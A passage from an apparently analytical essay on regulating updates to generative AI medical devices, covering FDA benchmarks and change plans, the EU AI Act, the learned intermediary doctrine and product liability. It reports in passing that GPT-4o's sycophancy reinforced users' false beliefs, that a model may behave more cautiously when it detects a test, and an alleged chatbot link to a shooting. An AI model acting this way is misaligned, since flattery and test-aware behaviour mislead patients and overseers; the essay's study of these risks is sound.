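For products that give open-ended answers, the FDA is considering an approach modeled on how clinicians qualify. Medical schools test students on a range of skills and then supervise them with real patients, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. The FDA would combine benchmark tests with evidence from clinical settings, and would ask for more evidence about riskier products.

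Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks might cover. The table uses invented examples to show how benchmarks in five of these areas could reveal a harmful change after an update.

| Area | A change that the tests could reveal |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | The chatbot reassures a patient with chest pain whom the old version sent to the hospital. |
| Staying within its role | After a long conversation, it begins to change doses that it should only explain. |
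| Admitting uncertainty | It gives a confident answer where medical evidence is disputed. |
| Reliability | Its advice changes when the patient rewords the question. |
| Performance across groups | It understands some dialects less well than before. |

The first area includes resistance to excessive reassurance. Tests for this might have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy before April 2025 if they had included people with delusions or people who wanted to stop their medication. The FDA also wants to evaluate conversations over several turns, because a chatbot that begins with general information can gradually start to direct the patient.

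A maker could use the same tests in a PCCP. It would run them on the new version, compare the scores with those from the original application, and release the update only if no score fell below the agreed limit. The FDA itself raises this possibility, describing a PCCP as one way to manage some changes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers among others, objects to the word "competency." In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to evaluate how well a device performs the specific tasks its maker intends it for. It also wants each test report to state where the system works reliably, where it does not and what remains uncertain. This suggestion is useful for updates because a general certificate of competence would be little evidence of how well the next version works. A doctor who passes an examination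 one year will probably still have the same skills the next, but a retrained model might not.

Benchmarks can reduce the amount of unmeasured behavior but cannot eliminate it. They will still miss most rare failures, and a model that detects a benchmark may behave more cautiously during the test than with patients. The FDA also recognizes the risk that questions from public tests are already in the training data.

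#### Testing with real patients' questions

Some clinical methods in the FDA's paper would make tests more realistic. In shadow deployment, the device receives real information during patients' care, but nobody acts on its answers. A maker could run an updated model this way alongside the old one and have clinicians examine where their answers differ. Real inputs should make it harder for the model to recognize a test.

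This works well for a system that reads X-rays, since both versions can assess the same image. In a long conversation it works less well, because the patient replies to the old version and the new version's answers never influence what the patient says next. Reviewers can judge each answer, but they cannot see whether the new version would have gradually encouraged a false belief over 30 messages. To find out, the maker would need actors playing patients, which the FDA also suggests, or a study in which real patients knowingly use the new version.

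#### More monitoring in exchange for more uncertainty

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty when authorizing a generative device if the maker promises closer monitoring afterward. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of the device's real answers, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favors this exchange. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody could have predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. The first argument is persuasive for updates, since any study of the original version gradually loses relevance. However, Innolitics has a commercial interest, because its customers are companies seeking clearance.

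Monitoring can find a failure only after it has reached a patient. Suppose patients hold 1 million conversations a month with a medical chatbot, and an update causes a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000. About 10 patients a month would receive such an answer. If clinicians review 10,000 randomly chosen conversations each month, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in the first month. After a year, the chance that they have seen at least one rises to about 70%, but by then about 120 patients have received one.

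The maker could do better by reviewing conversations that are more likely to contain problems, such as those about emergencies or stopping treatment. It could also release the update to 1% of patients first. This would reduce the expected number of dangerous answers in the first month from 10 to 0.1, but reviewers would need longer to find a rare fault.

If the FDA knowingly accepts greater uncertainty about a device, the patients who use it bear that uncertainty and help to discover the faults. It would be reasonable to give them a notice before they consent, like the one that *Estrada v. Jaques* requires for experimental treatment, even though an authorized device is not legally an experiment. FDA authorization can also affect an injured patient's ability to sue under state law, so accepting more uncertainty could reduce protection both before and after an injury.

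### When another company owns the model

Many medical devices that use generative AI will depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company develops and supplies. The FDA noted in a 2024 summary for its advisory committee that such products may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often." The device maker is responsible for the finished product but may not know when its supplier changes the model.

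A PCCP is difficult to write for a device that relies on a supplier's model, because the description of modifications has to list the specific changes the maker plans to make, and the maker cannot list what its supplier will do next year. The most it could promise is to treat any new model from the supplier as a planned change, run a fixed set of tests, and switch only if the new model passes. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such a broad description. In the discussion paper, the agency asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes to a supplier's model, and which should need its authorization beforehand.

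One way to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model is to repeat a standard test every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. A nightly test could reveal a large change quickly. The device maker would first need to measure how much the model's answers normally vary between runs and ignore differences within that range, so the test might miss a small but harmful change. It also reveals a change only after patients may have encountered it.

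Version pinning is safer, but the supplier can still retire the pinned version. If the supplier gives 90 days' notice and the device maker needs 60 days to test the replacement, the maker can switch in time under an authorized plan. But if the replacement fails one criterion and a new application takes another 120 days, the maker will be 90 days late. It might have to withdraw the device during that time, which could also harm patients. A contract with the supplier should therefore cover how long each version will remain available, as well as notice of changes.

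#### Confidential files for the regulator

The FDA has suggested that foundation model developers could voluntarily submit a confidential file about their models. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing trade secrets. According to Innolitics, the file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates.

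Such a file would be most useful for effects that the developer knows about but would not otherwise reveal to its customers, and less useful for effects it has not discovered. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not count as authorization of the model, so each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe. Because the file is confidential, doctors and patients would learn from it only what the device maker passes on.

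Developers also have little reason to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose." A developer that sells a model to millions of customers may not want extra obligations for the sake of a few device makers. Hospitals and device makers could create an incentive by buying only from developers that submit a file.

#### Who should answer for the update?

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that the companies making these devices are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong when applied to updates, because a doctor sees a few patients' results and may not know that a new version has arrived, while the company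 can test both versions on thousands of cases.

It is less clear which company should be responsible when one makes the device and another develops the model. The device maker knows how patients will use the product, but only the developer knows what changed in the model. The FDA's paper makes the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished device, which gives injured patients and regulators one company to turn to. This is fair to the device maker only if it can get the information it needs or refuse an update that the developer will not explain.

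The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal guidance may take years. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019, five years before its final guidance on PCCPs.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea. Providers of high-risk AI systems must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this itself or involves an outside body. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

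Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

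Under this wording, retraining the intensive care software would not in itself count against the company, because the company had planned it. But it had not planned to shorten the warning time. If the shorter warning time meant that the software no longer met the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy or risk management, a regulator could argue that the update was a substantial modification. The company could not easily reply that it had planned to retrain the model, because it had not foreseen this change in performance.

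The European test is harder to apply on the day of release, however. A US maker has to ask whether a change *could* significantly affect safety, while a European provider has to ask whether an unplanned change *does* affect compliance, which it may not know yet. If the provider discovers such an effect six months later, the Act would treat the update as one that should have had a new assessment, but patients would already have used it. The US threshold is better suited to uncertainty before release, while the European definition gives regulators a clearer basis for acting once someone discovers an unplanned effect.

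Regulators and courts have had little chance to test these arguments. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Drift and the choice of comparison

In 2026 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had an expert group working on drift, a change in how well a system performs during use. Drift can happen without any update, for example when the patient population ages or a hospital buys scanners that produce slightly different images. That October, British and American regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

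Drift complicates any plan that compares a new version with the old one. Suppose a diagnostic system detected 90% of cases when the regulator authorized it, but three years later detects only 82% in current patients. An update that detects 85% is better than the version in use but worse than the version the regulator accepted. A plan that requires only "no worse than the current version" would allow the update and could keep allowing a slow decline, while one that requires 90% would block it and leave patients with the 82% version.

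The manufacturer and the regulator could avoid this by agreeing on two limits. The manufacturer could release an update that improves on the current version, but it would have to tell the regulator and the hospitals if performance on current patients fell below a fixed minimum. It would need recent patient records to measure that performance, because tests on the original records would show no drift.

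## Is warning the doctor enough when the software keeps changing?

In the United States, under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor, who decides what to prescribe and what to tell the patient. Notices under a predetermined change control plan also go mainly to hospitals and doctors. Courts developed the doctrine for drugs, which stay the same from one prescription to the next. Medical software can change while a doctor is still treating the same patient, so a warning that was accurate in March may describe a version no longer in use by June.

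### The case that gave the doctrine its name

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeals decision that courts usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, daily for about four years. The drug destroys retinal cells in a small percentage of patients, and doctors could not predict which patients. Cornish permanently lost much of her vision.

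A British medical journal first described the condition in October 1959, almost a year after Cornish began taking Aralen. In June 1960 Sterling added retinal damage to its "product card," a summary of facts about the drug, and its sales representatives later gave the new card to doctors. The company did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

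The revised card mentioned the risk, but the jury heard evidence that doctors did not regularly consult these cards and might not notice a change in one. The Eighth Circuit held that the jury could reasonably find the warning too late, and upheld an $80,000 judgment. A software company takes a similar legal risk if it posts an accurate changelog where few doctors will read it.

Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court rejected this argument. If Sterling had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable whatever they did or failed to do.

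Companies now use the doctrine as a defense, but in this case it helped the patient. Sterling had argued that it owed no warning about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would have. Some courts had accepted this argument for over-the-counter products, partly because a warning about an allergy is useless to buyers who do not know they have it. The Eighth Circuit thought prescription drugs were different because a doctor who knows the symptoms of a side effect can watch for them and stop the treatment, especially if the injury develops slowly. The original reason for warning doctors was therefore that they could use the warning to prevent harm.

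### Four premises

In 1974, Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the best-known justification for the doctrine, writing that a prescribing doctor makes an individual judgment based on "a knowledge of both patient and palliative." The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999) quotes this passage, but the majority thought it reflected an older kind of medicine.

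The doctrine is reasonable if four things are true:

- The doctor knows the product.
- The doctor can weigh its risks for this particular patient.
- The doctor stands between the maker and the patient, and can decide against using the product.
- The doctor receives an adequate warning. If the warning is inadequate or misleading, the maker remains liable.

### When the maker must warn patients directly

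Courts have made exceptions where the doctor plays little part in the decision. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), Glynn Davis contracted polio after taking Wyeth's vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. No doctor at the clinic weighed the risks for each person, so the court held that Wyeth had to warn the people taking the vaccine. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts made an exception for oral contraceptives because women often choose the pill themselves and may discuss it with a doctor only once a year.

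In the New Jersey case, women sued Wyeth over its advertising for Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant under the skin of the arm. Wyeth had promoted it on television and in women's magazines from 1991. The women said the advertisements praised its convenience but left out its side effects, including pain and scarring from its removal. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can be liable to them if its advertising does not adequately warn them.

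The majority argued that drug companies could no longer say they had no way to reach patients, since they had spent $1.3 billion on advertising to consumers in 1998. It also cited a 1997 FDA survey of 1,000 patients, in which only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of their drugs. But it gave companies some protection by presuming that warnings that comply with FDA rules are adequate unless the patient proves otherwise. The two dissenting judges believed that New Jersey's product liability statute had clearly adopted the doctrine, and that the majority was ignoring the statute.

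In Centocor v. Hamilton (2012), by contrast, the Texas Supreme Court refused to create an exception to the doctrine for advertising to consumers, as Law360's *In Texas, The Learned Intermediary Doctrine Holds Steady* (2012) reported. During her first infusion of the drug Remicade, Patricia Hamilton had watched a video from its maker that did not mention the risk of a lupus-like illness, though her doctors knew about that risk. A lower court had allowed her to recover damages because the company had misled her directly. By 2012, the highest courts of at least 35 states had adopted or approved some form of the doctrine, and only West Virginia's had rejected it altogether.

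The two courts disagreed about whether a doctor's judgment still protects a patient whom the maker has already tried to persuade. With software updates, it matters more whether the doctor has the information to exercise that judgment. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a maker must warn the patient if it knows, or has reason to know, that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

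### An update between two appointments

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a patient's mole in March, and her software rates it as low risk. In July, the software's maker releases an update, which it describes as "improved accuracy." In September, the dermatologist photographs the mole again, and the software rates it as high risk.

The dermatologist still stands between the maker and the patient, and she can order a biopsy. But most of her experience with the product is with the old version. To weigh the new rating, she needs to know whether the mole has changed or only the software has, and the maker's notice does not help her determine that.

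Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking*, calls this kind of difficulty update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a system cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. It is a special case of the more familiar problem that experts often cannot say why a model gives a particular output at all.

Some tools try to explain a model's output, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced a rating. They describe only the version in use, so they cannot show the doctor what an update changed. They also only approximate the model's reasoning. Hatherley cites research in which such tools produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

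The dermatologist could learn more by running the March photograph through the new version. If the new version rates that photograph as high risk too, the update probably accounts for the change in rating. If it rates the photograph as low risk, the software is responding to a difference between the two photographs, which might be a change in the mole or just different lighting. Either way, she still wouldn't know which version is right. She can run this test only if she has kept the photograph and knows that the maker has updated the software.

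Hatherley suggests developing tools that could explain why two versions of the software gave different answers in similar cases. Researchers have paid little attention to such tools so far. The tools would probably be approximate, and they would give busy doctors another thing to interpret.

One objection is that people change their advice too. A senior colleague may recommend one treatment this year and another the next, and medical bodies revise their guidelines without every doctor learning why. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague to explain, that small updates can change a model's answers dramatically, and that one system can affect millions of decisions. The first reply bears most directly on informed consent, because a doctor who sees only a changed rating and can't question its source has little basis for weighing the new advice for a patient.

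### Why a doctor's trust may be misplaced after an update

Doctors who use a system over time learn where it tends to fail. They may find, for example, that it reads most scans well but makes more mistakes with patients who have had surgery. This experience makes them better intermediaries than any label could, but what they have learned can become wrong when the system is updated.

A measure called the compatibility score shows how this can happen even when the new version is more accurate. Bansal and colleagues introduced it in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), which Hatherley quotes. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

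compatibility score = cases both versions got right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose a hospital tests both versions on 1,000 past cases with known answers.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The update raises accuracy from 90% to 93%. Its compatibility score is 94.4%, because the new version is right in 850 of the 900 cases the old version got right. The update corrects 80 old errors but introduces 50 new ones, in cases where doctors had good reason to trust the software. An experienced user would therefore not expect 50 of the new version's 70 errors.

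Suppose a doctor has learned to recognize the 100 cases the old version gets wrong. She judges those herself and is right in 90 of them. In the other 900 she follows the software. Together they get 990 cases right.

If she keeps the same habits after the update, she still judges the same 100 cases herself and gets 90 right. She follows the software in the other 900, where it is now right in only 850, so together they get 940 right. The software alone is 3 percentage points more accurate than before, but the doctor and the software together are 5 points less accurate. Real doctors know a system's weaknesses less exactly than this, so the drop would usually be smaller.

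Bansal and colleagues found a drop of this kind in 2019. According to Hatherley, updates disrupted people's understanding of the AI they were working with, and the joint accuracy of person and system fell steeply. Accuracy returned to its earlier level as people learned how the new version behaved. Today's clinical systems and their users may behave differently from those in the 2019 experiment. In their 2026 blood sugar study, Bilionis and colleagues counted the predictions that an update changed but did not measure how doctors or families responded to them. The 2019 result is good evidence that the problem can occur, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how large the drop will be or how long it will last.

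With the old version right in 900 cases and the new one in 930, the compatibility score could be anywhere from 92.2% to 100%. At 100%, the update would introduce no new errors, and a doctor could safely keep her old habits.

A company could aim for a high score, but this tends to reduce the gain in accuracy. The score also requires known answers, which are not always available in medicine. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which has no universally agreed definition or test. The score also counts every new error equally, whether it is a missed cancer or an unnecessary second scan.

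The usefulness of a warning depends mostly on whether the new errors have something in common. If 40 of 50 new errors involve patients with scars, the maker can tell doctors to check those patients more carefully. That would be like telling Cornish's doctors which symptoms to look for. If the errors follow no recognizable pattern, the maker can only advise doctors to check everything for a while, which they may not have time to do.

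### When a hospital installs the update

The software's maker may send its notice to a large hospital's IT department, which installs the update for everyone. A doctor may discover the change only when the software behaves oddly. She still decides on treatment, but she did not choose the new version and may not be able to return to the old one.

The doctrine assumes that one person knows both the product and the patient. A central update divides this knowledge. The hospital can know about the new version, test it on local records and delay it, but it does not know each patient. The doctor does, but may not know about the new version. A warning to the hospital therefore protects patients only if the hospital passes on what its doctors need to know.

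Sometimes no doctor checks the software's result. In *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, Sundholm imagines a tool for reading medical images where accepted practice is for a doctor to review an image only if the software detects disease. If the tool misses a patient's disease, no doctor looks at that image. Sundholm argues that the doctors have not been negligent, because they followed accepted practice. They also had no chance to act as intermediaries for that patient, however good the maker's warning was.

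Different hospitals may also use different versions. Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish changes in a system over time, which they call diachronic evolution, from differences between copies at different sites, which they call synchronic variation. Copies diverge if each keeps learning from its own hospital's patients. A doctor who works at two hospitals could then enter the same symptoms and history at both and receive different diagnoses. Ordinary updates could have a similar effect if one hospital installs a new version in May and another waits until September.

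A single warning from the maker is less useful when each hospital's copy of the software changes differently, because a known weakness may have disappeared at one hospital and worsened at another. Developers can sometimes keep all copies the same by training them jointly without moving data out of any hospital. But this requires expensive equipment, and a shared model may suit some hospitals' patients less well than a local one would.

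Hatherley and Sparrow acknowledge that doctors already adapt to different equipment when they move between hospitals. Continuing education exists partly because treatments and tests change. But Hatherley and Sparrow worry that systems that keep learning may change faster than doctors can adapt.

### Chatbots that patients use alone

When a person asks a general chatbot about a symptom, no doctor has prescribed the chatbot, knows which version the person is using or can stop them from following its advice. The first three premises fail, and warning doctors would do little for the user. Davis v. Wyeth is the closest precedent among the exceptions, but a court might not need an exception. The doctrine has no obvious application without a prescription or a doctor, and the ordinary duty to warn users would apply instead.

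The harder case is a chatbot that a clinic recommends to its patients. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a diabetes chatbot and sees her once a year, while the company updates it every month. The doctor chose the product, so he is an intermediary at the beginning. But the patient will have used about a dozen versions by her next appointment, and the doctor may not have read any of the conversations. The Massachusetts court's reasoning about contraceptives fits this situation well.

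Remote care can weaken the doctor's role in a similar way. In *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, Schweikart (2021) thinks the doctrine could protect makers of medical AI from claims over risks they have disclosed to doctors. But he notes that the doctrine loses some of its purpose in telemedicine, where doctors are further from their patients. He quotes the lawyers Danny Tobey and Allie Cohen, who point out that a doctor's warning starts to resemble a label when it arrives only as an online message after the prescription.

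Warning users directly also has limits. The Eighth Circuit described courts' doubts about allergy warnings for buyers who do not know they are allergic. A warning that a chatbot may reinforce false beliefs has the same weakness, because the users in most danger may be sure their beliefs are true. OpenAI could have given ChatGPT's users such a warning in April 2025. It might have helped many of them, but it would probably have done less for the person who was hearing radio signals through the walls.

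### Should the doctrine survive?

Supporters of the doctrine can argue that it already deals with careless updates. It protects a company only if the warning to the doctor is adequate, so a company that changes its software without giving doctors useful information loses the protection. Doctors can also relate a risk to a patient's history, while a patient who reads a technical notice on her own may stop a treatment she needs. These are good reasons to keep the doctrine where a doctor knows about the update and reviews the software's advice.

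The arguments for warning only the doctor are less persuasive when the maker does not know what the update has changed. The maker could tell doctors that the new version "may behave differently," but that is true of almost every update. If courts accepted that warning as adequate, the maker would have passed the risk to doctors without giving them any way to reduce it. *Sterling* suggests a stricter standard, because the court valued the warning for helping doctors recognize the injury in time.

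A second option is to treat the hospital as the main intermediary. Hospitals can compare versions before installing them, and they see far more cases than any one doctor. US courts have also held hospitals responsible for failing to maintain safe conditions for care. But a small clinic may have nobody who can run such a comparison, and some suppliers may update their software remotely without giving the customer a choice. It would be unfair to hold a hospital responsible for an update it could not test or refuse.

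Sundholm also opposes making hospitals solely liable, since doctors and developers contribute to the use of the system too. He doubts that existing claims would work against developers. A claim over a missing warning requires a foreseeable risk, and the risks of a system that keeps changing are hard to foresee. His solution is common enterprise liability, which would make developers, hospitals and doctors jointly liable when their shared use of an opaque system injures a patient. The patient would not have to prove which of them was at fault. However, a doctor could then share liability for an update she never heard of, and a developer could share the cost of its mistakes with its customers.

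The third option is to require direct warnings to patients. This option is strongest when patients use the software themselves, or when the maker knows that no doctor will review its output. It is weaker for a patient in intensive care, who can't act on a notice about the alarm software. Courts can treat these situations differently without abandoning the doctrine, because the Restatement's test is whether health professionals can reduce the risk.

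Courts have had few chances to apply these ideas to AI, so in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha looked at 51 cases about physical injuries involving software in general. Three situations recurred: faults in software that hospitals use to manage care, doctors' reliance on software when making decisions, and faults in software built into medical devices. An update could cause any of these, but the learned intermediary doctrine best fits the second, because it is the only one in which a doctor necessarily considers the software's advice before it affects the patient.

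For some high-risk devices, it may make little difference whom the maker should have warned. *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence* (Tschider, 2021) explains that federal law bars most state-law injury claims over devices that have gone through the FDA's most extensive review. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement. Tschider's proposals omit claims about labels and warnings, largely because federal appeals courts seem likely to dismiss them.

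## Is a maker liable in the United States for effects it did not know of?

In most US states, a maker that gave no useful warning can defend itself by saying it did not know about the effect only if nobody could reasonably have found it. Courts treat a maker as knowing what reasonable testing would have shown, and some claims about a product's design do not depend on what the maker knew.

### What each claim requires the maker to know

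Product liability is mostly state law, and an injured person can usually bring several claims over the same event.

Under the usual rule for failure to warn, as Stein summarizes it, a seller must warn about dangers it knows of or should know of, unless they are undisputed common knowledge.

Courts use two main tests for design-defect claims. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and often require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A jury can apply this test without considering what the maker knew. California allows it only when people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, so the test may not apply to some technical failures of AI.

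A maker is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, for example in testing a product or monitoring it after release. The plaintiff must show that the maker could have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred.

Many states call the first two claims "strict liability," because the plaintiff does not have to prove the maker was careless. For years, courts disagreed about whether strict liability should cover dangers no one could have known about.

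### How courts came to excuse unknowable risks

In Beshada v. Johns-Manville (1982), workers with asbestos-related diseases sued the companies that had made the asbestos products. The companies replied that nobody had known of the danger when they sold the products. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that this was no defense to a strict liability claim, even if true. It reasoned that the makers could spread the cost of injuries among everyone who bought the products, that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, and that trials about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would be slow, expensive and confusing.

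Two years later, the same court largely retreated from Beshada in Feldman v. Lederle (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned gray after she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child. The court held that a drug maker has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and it limited Beshada to its own circumstances. But it held the maker to the knowledge of an expert in the field and required it to prove that the information was not reasonably available. It also held that a maker must warn once it learns of a danger, and there was evidence that Lederle had learned of this one while Feldman was still taking the drug.

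California took a similar position in Anderson v. Owens-Corning (1991), another asbestos case. Its supreme court allowed makers to argue that a risk was neither known nor knowable, given the best scientific knowledge available when they distributed the product. The rule is still stricter than negligence, because a company can be liable for not warning of a known risk even if it reasonably decided that the risk was too small to mention.

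In 1998, Massachusetts was one of the few states that still judged a maker's warnings with hindsight. Its highest court abandoned that approach that year in Vassallo v. Baxter, a case about silicone breast implants. Makers would no longer be liable for failing to warn of risks they could not reasonably have foreseen or found through reasonable testing before sale. Florence Vassallo kept her award because the jury had also found negligence.

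The Restatement (Third) of Torts, published the same year, takes the same view of design and warnings. It limits liability to foreseeable risks but treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Not every state follows it. In 2015, Florida's supreme court rejected its approach to design defects and kept the consumer-expectations test.

### Should a maker pay for what nobody could know?

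The Beshada court's argument about incentives seems weakest for an undiscoverable effect, because no amount of testing would have found it. But a developer that expects to pay for unknown effects also has a reason to take precautions other than testing, such as releasing an update to 1% of users first, keeping the old version ready and paying for research into better tests. It is also hard for a court to tell whether an effect was undiscoverable or nobody tried to find it.

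Spreading the loss works best when many customers pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update injures 500 people at a cost of $200,000 each. Bearing that cost alone would ruin some of them, but splitting the $100 million total among 20 million subscribers would cost each subscriber $5. However, a company must set its price or buy insurance before it knows about the risk, and an insurer with no data on an effect may charge a lot or refuse to cover it.

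People also disagree about fairness. It seems wrong to blame a company for an effect it couldn't have known about, but the injured person couldn't have known either, and the company earned money from the product. Together, these points favor compensating the injured person without blaming the company. Congress took that approach for childhood vaccines in 1986, when it created a fund that pays for certain injuries without proof of fault.

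The most serious objection to liability is that it may keep useful products off the market. Stein describes how drug and device makers held back from developing countermeasures to terrorism because Congress had not protected them from liability. Congress then granted immunity in the PREP Act, which later covered COVID-19 vaccines. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that lawsuits could "extinguish the AI industry," but only as one possible outcome.

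Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that liability is especially useful when risks are uncertain. Regulators cannot write good rules for dangers they do not understand, but lawsuits by injured people uncover information that regulators can use. Her example is hydraulic fracturing (fracking), a method of extracting oil and gas whose effects on groundwater were unclear when companies began using it. She also reports that the law professor Thomas Merrill drew a contrary lesson from fracking, because Europe held back out of worry while the United States went ahead, and many of the feared harms never occurred. Merrill's point counts mainly against banning a technology in advance, because a country can allow a technology and still make companies pay for the injuries it causes.

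These arguments support liability more strongly for model updates than for new drugs. A patient may need a new drug because no other treatment works, so if liability deters its maker, people could die. Users of an updated chatbot usually have a working version already, and a developer that fears liability can delay the update without taking the product away. This difference is smaller if the old version has a dangerous fault that the update corrects.

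### The duty to warn after release

Even a maker that could not have known about a danger at the time of sale may have to warn people later. Under the Restatement, a seller has this duty if a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
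- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A chatbot company can message every account and may be able to search stored conversations for users who received dangerous advice, whereas a toaster manufacturer may not know who owns its toasters. The chatbot company will therefore usually meet the second and third conditions, so its duty depends mostly on when it learned of the risk and how serious the risk is.

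Removing a bad version does not necessarily end the duty to warn. If an updated chatbot has encouraged a user to stop taking medication, the company may still need to tell that user to see a doctor after it restores the old model. A general announcement that the company has corrected the model's tone would not make the danger clear.

It is also unclear when a hosted model is "sold". A drug company no longer controls a pill after selling it, but an AI developer runs the model again for every conversation. A court could therefore judge the developer by what it knew on the day of the harmful conversation, rather than the day it released the update. Ignorance could then be a defense for harm in the first week after release, but not for harm in the second week if users had complained by then.

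### Applying the rules to the four states of knowledge

An update's effect may be withheld, discoverable, unspecified or undiscoverable, depending on what the developer knew or could have found at release. The table shows how strong each claim would probably be if the effect injured someone.

| Effect | Failure to warn | Negligence | Design defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Strong, perhaps with punitive damages | Strong | Strong if a safer design was available |
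| Discoverable | Strong, because courts treat the maker as knowing of it | Strong, for inadequate testing | Strong if a safer design was available |
| Unspecified | Weak under the Restatement, perhaps stronger in California | Weak, unless the maker failed to monitor the release | Possible under the consumer-expectations test |
| Undiscoverable | Fails in most states | Fails, unless the maker reacted too slowly afterward | Possible under the consumer-expectations test |

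The states differ most over unspecified effects, which some available method could have found but no reasonable test would have singled out. Under the Restatement, the maker is responsible only for what reasonable testing would reveal, so it probably would not have had to warn of such an effect. Under Anderson, a plaintiff could argue that the effect was scientifically knowable because the method existed. The maker would reply that knowledge means what scientists had established, not what they might have learned from an experiment no one had a reason to run.

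In every case, the plaintiff must also prove that the effect caused the injury. This can be difficult with a chatbot, because the user may have been ill or in distress beforehand and the old version might have given the same answer.

### When is a behavior knowable?

Almost any behavior of a language model would appear in a test given the right prompt. If courts treated every such behavior as knowable, the knowledge requirement would hardly limit developers' liability. But a developer could avoid liability by not looking for problems if courts counted only those that someone had already documented.

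It would be more sensible to ask whether a competent specialist would have tried a similar prompt, given what the update changed and who uses the product. For example, a developer that starts rewarding answers that users like has an obvious reason to test for flattery, even if it does not think of the exact conversation that later causes harm.

A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge, can help decide how much testing is reasonable. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution and

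B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose that a developer could spend $200,000 testing whether an update encourages people to stop taking their medication. There is a 2% chance that the update has this fault, the test would detect it half the time, and the fault would cause $50 million in harm. The test therefore has a 1% chance of preventing the harm, which makes the expected loss it would prevent $500,000. Skipping the test would be negligent. If the fault were instead a habit of mentioning goblins that would cost users $100,000 in total, the same test would prevent an expected loss of only $1,000.

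Nobody can measure these figures precisely before release, and courts rarely calculate them. The formula still explains why a developer must look harder for dangerous behavior than for strange behavior, and why automated testing raises the legal standard by making tests cheaper. If the price of the first test fell to $2,000, a developer would need a very good reason to skip it.

The two sides in a lawsuit usually describe the risk at different levels of detail, and whether a court finds the harm foreseeable may depend on which description it adopts. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that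 particular attack, but it is much easier to foresee that some users will discuss violence with a chatbot and that a model might respond badly.

### Do testers' doubts count as notice?

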